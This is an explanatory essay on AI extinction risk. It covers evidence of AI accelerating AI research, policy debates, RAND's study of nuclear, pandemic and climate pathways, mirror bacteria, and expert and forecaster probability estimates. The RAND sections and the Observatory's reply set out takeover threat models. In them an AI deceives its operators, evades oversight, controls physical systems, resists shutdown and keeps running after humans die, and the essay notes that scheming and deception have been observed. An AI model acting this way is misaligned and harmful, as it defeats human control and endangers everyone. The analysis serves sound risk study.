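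The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on in an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that sixty years had produced no sign of it. In his account, experiments with self-improving systems had stalled after a cycle or two, human researchers had originated every major advance in AI, and progress was becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

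Two of his measurements could not have settled the question even then. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. He also presented a smooth curve of AI progress as evidence that no acceleration had occurred, but he had calculated it by applying a standard formula to the growth in computing power. If AI had been discovering better training methods, the curve would not have shown it.

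By late 2026 there was much better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The 26% does not measure how much faster research became. If the amount of work were fixed and Claude did its share instantly, people would still have to do the remaining 74%, so the whole would finish 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

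The speed at which models improve is a more direct measure. In August Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet, in its view, doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The outside evaluator METR then investigated with unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

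Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its own safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential version. Outsiders cannot fully check the findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

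AI may be much better at some parts of research than at others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent's paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

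The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

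Kirgis and colleagues had only five runs, counting two pilots, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The team also did not know how much of the work at frontier developers requires open-ended research rather than improving a score that a computer can check. If most of the work is checkable in this way, AI could greatly speed up its own development while remaining a poor independent scientist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such a division of labour, in which the company's automated "research intern" could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

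AI has also solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. But mathematical research doesn't require patients or factories, and a computer can often check a proof. New drugs still have to go through trials, and new economic policies have to be tried on real people, so success in mathematics is poor evidence that AI could quickly gain power over the physical world.

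El Louadi's claim that AI showed no sign of accelerating its own development is now out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which is also out of date if METR's estimate is roughly right. They maintained that their main argument did not depend on this claim, because the chief limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and better design cannot remove them. But they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Faster research gives institutions less time to prepare, even though it does not build power stations or change hospitals' routines.

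### Where the two camps part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk by different speakers, and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The share was 37% for arguments about jobs. Opponents on existential risk disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts or values.

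The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of AI. But LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time for countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

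Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a dispute about present facts, which is whether people are adopting AI quickly. But the finding matches the main disagreement between them and MIRI. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to take power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it will have only as much power as people give it. METR's estimate is relevant to how soon such systems might arrive, but it cannot show which side is right about power.

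Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison works only if decisive evidence about AI also arrives in time. Astronomers can watch an asteroid without changing its course, but companies learn about more capable AI by building it.

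### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They oppose most nonproliferation measures, their term for limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI. One reason is that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect against fraud without relying on the model to identify it. For biological weapons, they would put the main barriers where people order genetic material and dangerous supplies.

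They also think restrictions would break easily. The methods for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their 2026 essay they estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the most advanced models. A government that tried to keep them further behind would have to control which models companies released and perhaps what researchers published, and a cheaper training method could still defeat those controls. If the controls worked, a few companies would hold most of the power and expertise. Many services would then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

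Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some restrictions. They think a government measure needs stronger justification the more it targets harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them or bypasses the normal legislative process. By this standard they regard export controls on chips as modest, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They cite encryption software as a cautionary example. The US government restricted its export, proposed compulsory access for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

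Resilience also requires a lot from government, though in a different way. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to strengthen their own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at this kind of work and has done little of it. Restricting a few companies is more tempting because a president can do it alone. The resilience proposal therefore supports the claim that governments are not enough on their own, but it depends on the patient policymaking that Narayanan and Kapoor find lacking.

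Some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help no matter who is right about superintelligence, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. Others conflict with the precautions that MIRI wants. Open-weight models spread power and help defenders, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous, and resilience is little use against a disaster that leaves no survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that compromise can resolve it. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course if AI starts to develop differently. Progress at a leading developer has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is a good reason to start preparing for that now.

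## Physical ways in which humans, or all life, could be killed

Very few disasters would kill everyone. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines whether an AI could kill everyone, but not why it might want to.

### RAND's test

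Vermeer explained the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by imagining an AI determined to kill everyone and working out how far it would get with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. A scenario counted only if everyone died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

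One workable plan would be enough to disprove the hypothesis. Three failed plans would not prove it, since an AI might find another method.

Human extinction is a very demanding standard. Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To reduce 8 billion people to 8,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in a million.

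### Nuclear war, disease and climate change

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that a RAND team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give an AI system a role in deciding whether to launch. An AI might deceive the people who decide, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or an AI might break into the control systems itself.

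Nuclear weapons would not cause extinction, in the team's view, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. But even less ash could ruin harvests for years, and Vermeer, who wrote that a nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction, still expected it to be cataclysmic.

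The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer called pandemics a plausible extinction threat and thought that engineered diseases, in combination, could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The report was more cautious. The team could not determine whether this was a likely way for humanity to die out, but could not rule it out either. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

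The team's most surprising result was about climate change. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, would make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of their hypothesis.

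However, they could not see what AI would contribute. People could make the gases without it, and the hard part would be hiding a huge industry for long enough. Scientists routinely measure the atmosphere's composition, so they would probably notice the gases in time to find the factories. Governments would then have to act against the owners.

These thresholds apply to each method used alone, but an attacker could combine methods. The report notes that a disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where survivors had gathered. A small population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the attack. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research, adds that some natural catastrophes in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Survivors without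 medicine, trade or stored food would be less able to endure one than people are now.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things:

1. the goal of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover the plan;
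4. the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

These are also the warning signs. An agent that hides its actions from its operators is a sign of the third, and chemical plants or power stations that run without staff are signs of the second and fourth. Vermeer thought someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and noted that developers had already observed scheming and deception in their systems.

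Today's models are still far from being able to kill everyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) reported that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. It also noted recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own. Operating without people is probably the hardest requirement, but robots could make it easier to meet. A RAND paper on robotics said that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although it expected the robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings.

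People could also supply some of what an AI lacks. A group that wanted humanity to die out could provide the goal, and its members could do physical work that an AI would otherwise need robots to do. But each additional member might reveal the plan, and the group would still have to reach the survivors.

Vermeer opposed a halt to AI development. He wanted fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent warming gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. Most of this is work for governments, and only the nine with nuclear weapons can dismantle them. He argued that a halt makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, but someone could value the benefits highly and still be willing to wait for them.

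### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection was that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%, whereas RAND's thresholds require nearly 100%. The Observatory argued that once an AI had taken control, it could kill the rest by any method and at any speed.

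The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it is. Germany had an army in the country and could threaten to bomb more cities, and an AI would need some equivalent. The example also leaves out that the occupation ended five years later because other countries defeated Germany. But that is a reason to take the Observatory's point seriously, because if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be nobody outside to liberate it.

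The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied, and accused the team of trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. A reader of the essay answered that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should name a method RAND had missed. Both have a point, since RAND's team could not check every method, but no study could be reassuring if unnamed methods counted as evidence.

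The Observatory admitted that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its scenario. RAND's figures apply to an AI trying to kill everyone while governments, armies and hospitals are still working against it. They are much less relevant once people have lost control, so the Observatory's objection is only as strong as the case that an AI could take control.

### Mirror bacteria

RAND's team studied threats to people. Mirror bacteria would threaten animals and plants as well. They are hypothetical organisms, and nobody has made one.

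Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror image, which differs from the original as a left hand differs from a right. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an explanatory essay from the time of the first warning, gives the example of glucose, the sugar that people burn for energy, which has a mirror-image form made of the same atoms. Living things almost always use only one form of each molecule. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all of them, including its proteins and DNA.

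Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Many of the body's defences might fail to attach to a mirror bacterium or break it down, just as a right hand does not fit a left glove. The defences of other animals and plants might fail too. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might also not attack it, so it could spread through soil and water as well as between hosts.

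*Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning by Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2024. Its 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some of them later wrote in *Think Global Health* that scientists could build mirror organisms within 10 to 30 years and that the threat could be extraordinary.

Mirror bacteria would partly remove what RAND's team considered the most important obstacle to human extinction in a pandemic, the survival of isolated communities. An isolated community can survive a human disease by keeping infected people out, but it could not easily keep out bacteria that lived in the soil and destroyed its crops. The extinction of all life is still very unlikely, since many microbes would probably survive. The fear is that mirror bacteria would do enormous damage to plants and animals and kill people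 through both infection and hunger.

The prediction also has weak points. Mirror bacteria could not use most natural food, because its molecules would have the wrong form, so they might grow slowly and lose out to ordinary bacteria. No mirror bacterium exists yet, so no one has seen one infect anything, and the only direct test would be to make one, which would create the danger. The warning therefore relies on what biologists know about individual molecules and immune systems. That is considerably better evidence than we have for how a superintelligence would behave.

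### How the scientists responded

Some of the signatories, including the first author, Kate Adamala, had spent years working towards mirror cells. Adamala changed direction after studying the risks. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They published a long technical report and arranged meetings, including at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, so that other scientists could check their reasoning. They did this without waiting for a law, at least ten years before anyone was likely to create one of these bacteria.

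The discussion soon widened beyond the original group. In October 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop about the biosafety and biosecurity of mirror life. The programme of a workshop at the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, a research centre at Arizona State University, included a session on alternative perspectives and the question of how governance could keep up "without overhyping risks or stifling beneficial work".

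The concern about stifling research is reasonable. Single mirror-image molecules are not alive and cannot multiply, and some could make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A ban on whole mirror-image organisms need not affect these molecules, but somebody has to decide how far research may go from molecules towards organisms. If scientists set the limit too early, they lose useful drugs, and if they set it too late, most of the difficult steps will already be public.

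AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes similar restraint among biologists. In 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists kept to it even though many disagreed. In 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health then made a condition of its funding. The experiments turned out to be mostly safe, and the rules became looser. Berg later said that the scientists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful without data.

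At Asilomar, scientists noticed the danger and stopped, and a government agency then enforced the rules. This supports the view that governments need outside help. Mirror bacteria are still at the earlier stage, when restraint depends on researchers agreeing. A laboratory that disagreed could carry on, and a government could do so in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than advanced AI, because few laboratories could make them and no company earns billions of dollars from them.

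AI's role in this danger is still largely inferred. The scientists were warning about human research, and the danger would exist without AI. But their estimate of 10 to 30 years dates from late 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and AI could shorten that time by helping to design the many parts of a mirror cell. Someone would still have to make those parts and get them to work together in a laboratory, where AI speeds up work less than it does in mathematics or programming. An AI or a person who wanted to cause extinction might also see mirror bacteria as a way to do it. The best protection is that nobody has yet completed the last steps in making them.

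### Heat as a side effect

Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. This conclusion does not cover slow changes that kill as a by-product of something else, as the spread of plants did in the Devonian period.

Waste heat offers a simple example. Practically all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 0.055 terawatts (TW), which has almost no effect on the global climate. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, so 1% of this is 1,200 TW. If data centres' use of electricity grew by 15% a year, the time needed to reach that level would be

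ln(1,200 / 0.055) / ln(1.15) ≈ 71 years

This illustrates how steady growth adds up and is not a forecast. After about 42 years, data centres would use as much energy as humanity uses today for all purposes, roughly 20 TW. After 71 years, they would use 60 times that amount.

The Earth radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat raises its temperature by about a quarter of 1%. Seen from space, the Earth has an average temperature of about 255 degrees above absolute zero, so the increase would be about 0.6 °C. The true figure would be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. This alone would not kill everyone, but at the same rate of growth, the heat would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight only 16 or 17 years later, which by the same calculation would raise the temperature by about 6 °C.

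Growth might stop long before that for many reasons. Power stations, grids and chips cost money and take time to build. Engineers keep getting more computing from each unit of electricity, and customers may eventually have all the computing they want. At 5% growth a year, the 1% level would be about 205 years away instead of 71. Solar panels would also add much less heat than nuclear or fossil-fuel plants, because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, though they would need an enormous amount of land. Operators could also move some data centres into space.

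People would have another reason to stop, because they would suffer from the heat, and they could vote, protest or pass laws. The danger would arise if they had lost that influence over the economy. Machines can work at temperatures that kill crops, and AI systems that gave human welfare little weight would keep expanding until the heat interfered with their own goals. This could cause extinction without anyone wanting it. But people would first have to lose control and then fail to regain it over several decades, so this scenario does not avoid the Observatory's problem of explaining how an AI would take over.

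### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

A government has already had to judge whether one of its own projects might end all life. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist on the American project to build an atomic bomb, worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea undergo nuclear fusion. If each reaction released enough energy to start the next, fusion would spread around the world. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders.

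Their colleague Hans Bethe thought the fear was groundless. According to Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world*, he found unjustified assumptions in the calculations of Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility. Further work by several scientists supported Bethe. They calculated that hot air would always radiate away more energy than the reactions produced, so the fire would go out.

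The US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would destroy the world. When the flash lasted much longer than he expected, James Conant, a senior official watching the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Accounts differ on how much risk the scientists accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly less. AI Impacts points out that with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that he insisted ignition was "simply impossible".

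In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the last sentence of the scientists' official report, which called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. He takes this as evidence that those in charge went ahead without being certain. His point is weakened a little because the report appeared in 1946, a year after the test, so the scientists must have relied on earlier calculations. But those calculations can hardly have had better experimental support.

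This case counts partly against the view that states need outside help. The American government saw a possible danger, assigned capable people to study it and reached the right answer without public debate. It succeeded because physicists could calculate the answer and were free to disagree with each other. The government kept the report secret until 1973, so nobody outside could have corrected a mistake. The billions of people at risk had no say. Compton also believed he was in a race with Nazi Germany, although he told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

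A later case shows how outside criticism can help. In 1999 press reports raised the fear that a new particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. The physicists noted that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A team at the European laboratory CERN made a similar argument and calculated that the risk was at most two in a hundred million, which they considered safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that for 6 billion people this limit allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous, but he wanted experts with no stake in a project to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before it started.

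AI developers have no equation like the one for the bomb and no natural experiment like the cosmic rays. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed. Häggström compares this with the report on the bomb. The bomb scientists had to answer one question about physics, and their answer holds for every later explosion of the same kind, whereas AI companies have to make a new judgement for each more capable model. If every new model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the 35th power, or about 49%. Nobody knows whether the true risk for any model is near 2%.

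## How likely experts and forecasters think extinction is

Thousands of people have estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, though nobody can calculate it. Their estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 50%. The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X.

### Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate

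Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability himself. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

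Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), so his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet.

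Coxon described what other people think could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger estimated the probability that every human will be dead by September 2036. Hubinger's job puts him in an unusually good position to judge whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence, but it gives him no special knowledge of how an AI would reach the last survivors, which RAND's researchers considered the hardest part.

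### The survey of AI researchers

The best-known figure comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied (15% of those they reached). They asked about half of the respondents how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

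The question covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but are disempowered, though journalists often report the 5% as the probability of extinction alone. A researcher who answered 5% might have thought disempowerment was more likely than extinction.

A second group answered a slightly different question, about the same outcome if it resulted from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. No one was in more than one group, but naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome seem more likely. A third group considered only the next 100 years, and its median was 5% again, as if the time limit made no difference.

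The median has also hardly changed over the years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 5% median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues found the same in 2023, although over the previous year researchers had moved their date for an even chance of such machines from 2060 to 2047. Losing 13 years of preparation time might be expected to change their estimate of the danger. Researchers may be using 5% more as a round number meaning "unlikely, but too serious to ignore" than as a calculated estimate.

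These researchers have not forecast their own field well. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. AI started solving famous open problems about three years after that forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert at about 3%. The participants argued for months and were encouraged to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

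The institute later checked the forecasts whose dates had passed and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

Because of this mistake, the 0.4% looks too low, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.4% by multiplying the chance that extremely capable AI appears this century by the chance that it then kills everyone. If the first figure was 50%, the second was 0.8%, so replacing the 50% with certainty only doubles the total, to 0.8%. Correcting the first figure alone would raise the total to 10% only if that figure had started at 4%. Most of the gap between superforecasters and people like Hubinger must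 therefore come from what they expect such AI to do.

### Asking language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Kauk put the survey's first question to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the human researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

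The models' agreement is not a sign that they are right, because they learned from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably included the survey and other published estimates, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, researchers, forecasters or polls. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. People who ask several chatbots may therefore not get independent opinions.

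More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This is harder to explain as repetition of existing writing. More capable models might assess the danger better, but they might also reproduce more of what worried experts have written. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts against the idea that estimates rise as models improve.

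### Why the figures differ so much

The figures below answer different questions, and several of the differences are large enough to change the result on their own.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
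| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |

Wording can affect answers far more than it did for the AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the experimenters first showed them the odds of some very unlikely events. Most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and 0.001%, and when asked for a percentage they tend to say at least 1%.

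The period matters because a 10% risk within ten years is much more alarming than the same risk over a century. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean about 1% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.4% over 78 years would mean about 0.005%. His estimate is 25 times theirs in total, but about 200 times theirs per year. The danger may not be the same every year, though. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 may think that most of the risk falls in the years just after it arrives, and that people who survive those years will be fairly safe.

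The choice of respondents has an even clearer effect. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear Soares talk at Harvard about his book on superintelligence (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate rose from about 50% before the talk to 70% after it. The 89 people who answered both times had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and they were asked to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. An hour of argument can evidently raise newcomers' estimates substantially, but ten experts are too few to show anything about experts in general.

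AI researchers are also a selected group, since people who expected the technology to be disastrous may never have entered the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, so a skilled engineer who puts the risk at 1% may not have considered and rejected the arguments. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures. This could be because studying the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

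Loyalty to a group can raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior staff at AI companies are more concerned than junior ones. Senior staff know more, but they have also spent the longest among people who share that concern. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the staff of these companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Lambert acknowledges his own commitment to open-weight models, which he fears governments will restrict. Superforecasters also share an approach. They made their reputations by assuming that the world would mostly stay as it was, which works very well for predicting elections and wars but poorly for a technology that breaks with the past.

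### Why past extinctions cannot settle it

Weather forecasters know how good they are because they get constant feedback. If it rains on about 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain, they are well calibrated. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, because human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to score them.

The absence of past human extinction is weak evidence of safety, because people can only ever look back on a history in which humanity survived, whether the danger was large or small. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, which still gives some reason to think that asteroids and volcanoes rarely kill everyone, but is not evidence about a machine that nobody had built during that time. The many extinctions of other species are little help either, because none of those species died out from something it had invented.

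Forecasters can therefore only be tested on near-term questions, such as how soon AI will win a mathematics medal. Success on these is a much stronger reason to trust someone's view of AI progress than their view of what happens after AI surpasses all humans, which depends on steps nobody has yet observed. The estimates that Carlsmith and others built from premises also depend on such steps, but readers can at least see which premise they disagree with.

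### What the figures imply

With 8.3 billion people alive, the superforecasters' estimate means

0.004 × 8,300,000,000 ≈ 33 million expected deaths

and a risk of 10% means 830 million. An expected number of deaths is an average over possible futures. If the superforecasters are right, there is a 99.6% chance that AI does not cause extinction and a 0.4% chance that it kills everybody. The survey's 5% cannot go into this calculation, because it includes futures in which people survive.

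Even the lowest of these figures is enormous by the standards applied to other technologies. Adrian Kent, for example, objected to a risk limit for a particle collider that allowed 120 expected deaths. By such standards, AI is an extremely serious danger whether the chance of extinction is 0.4% or 10%.

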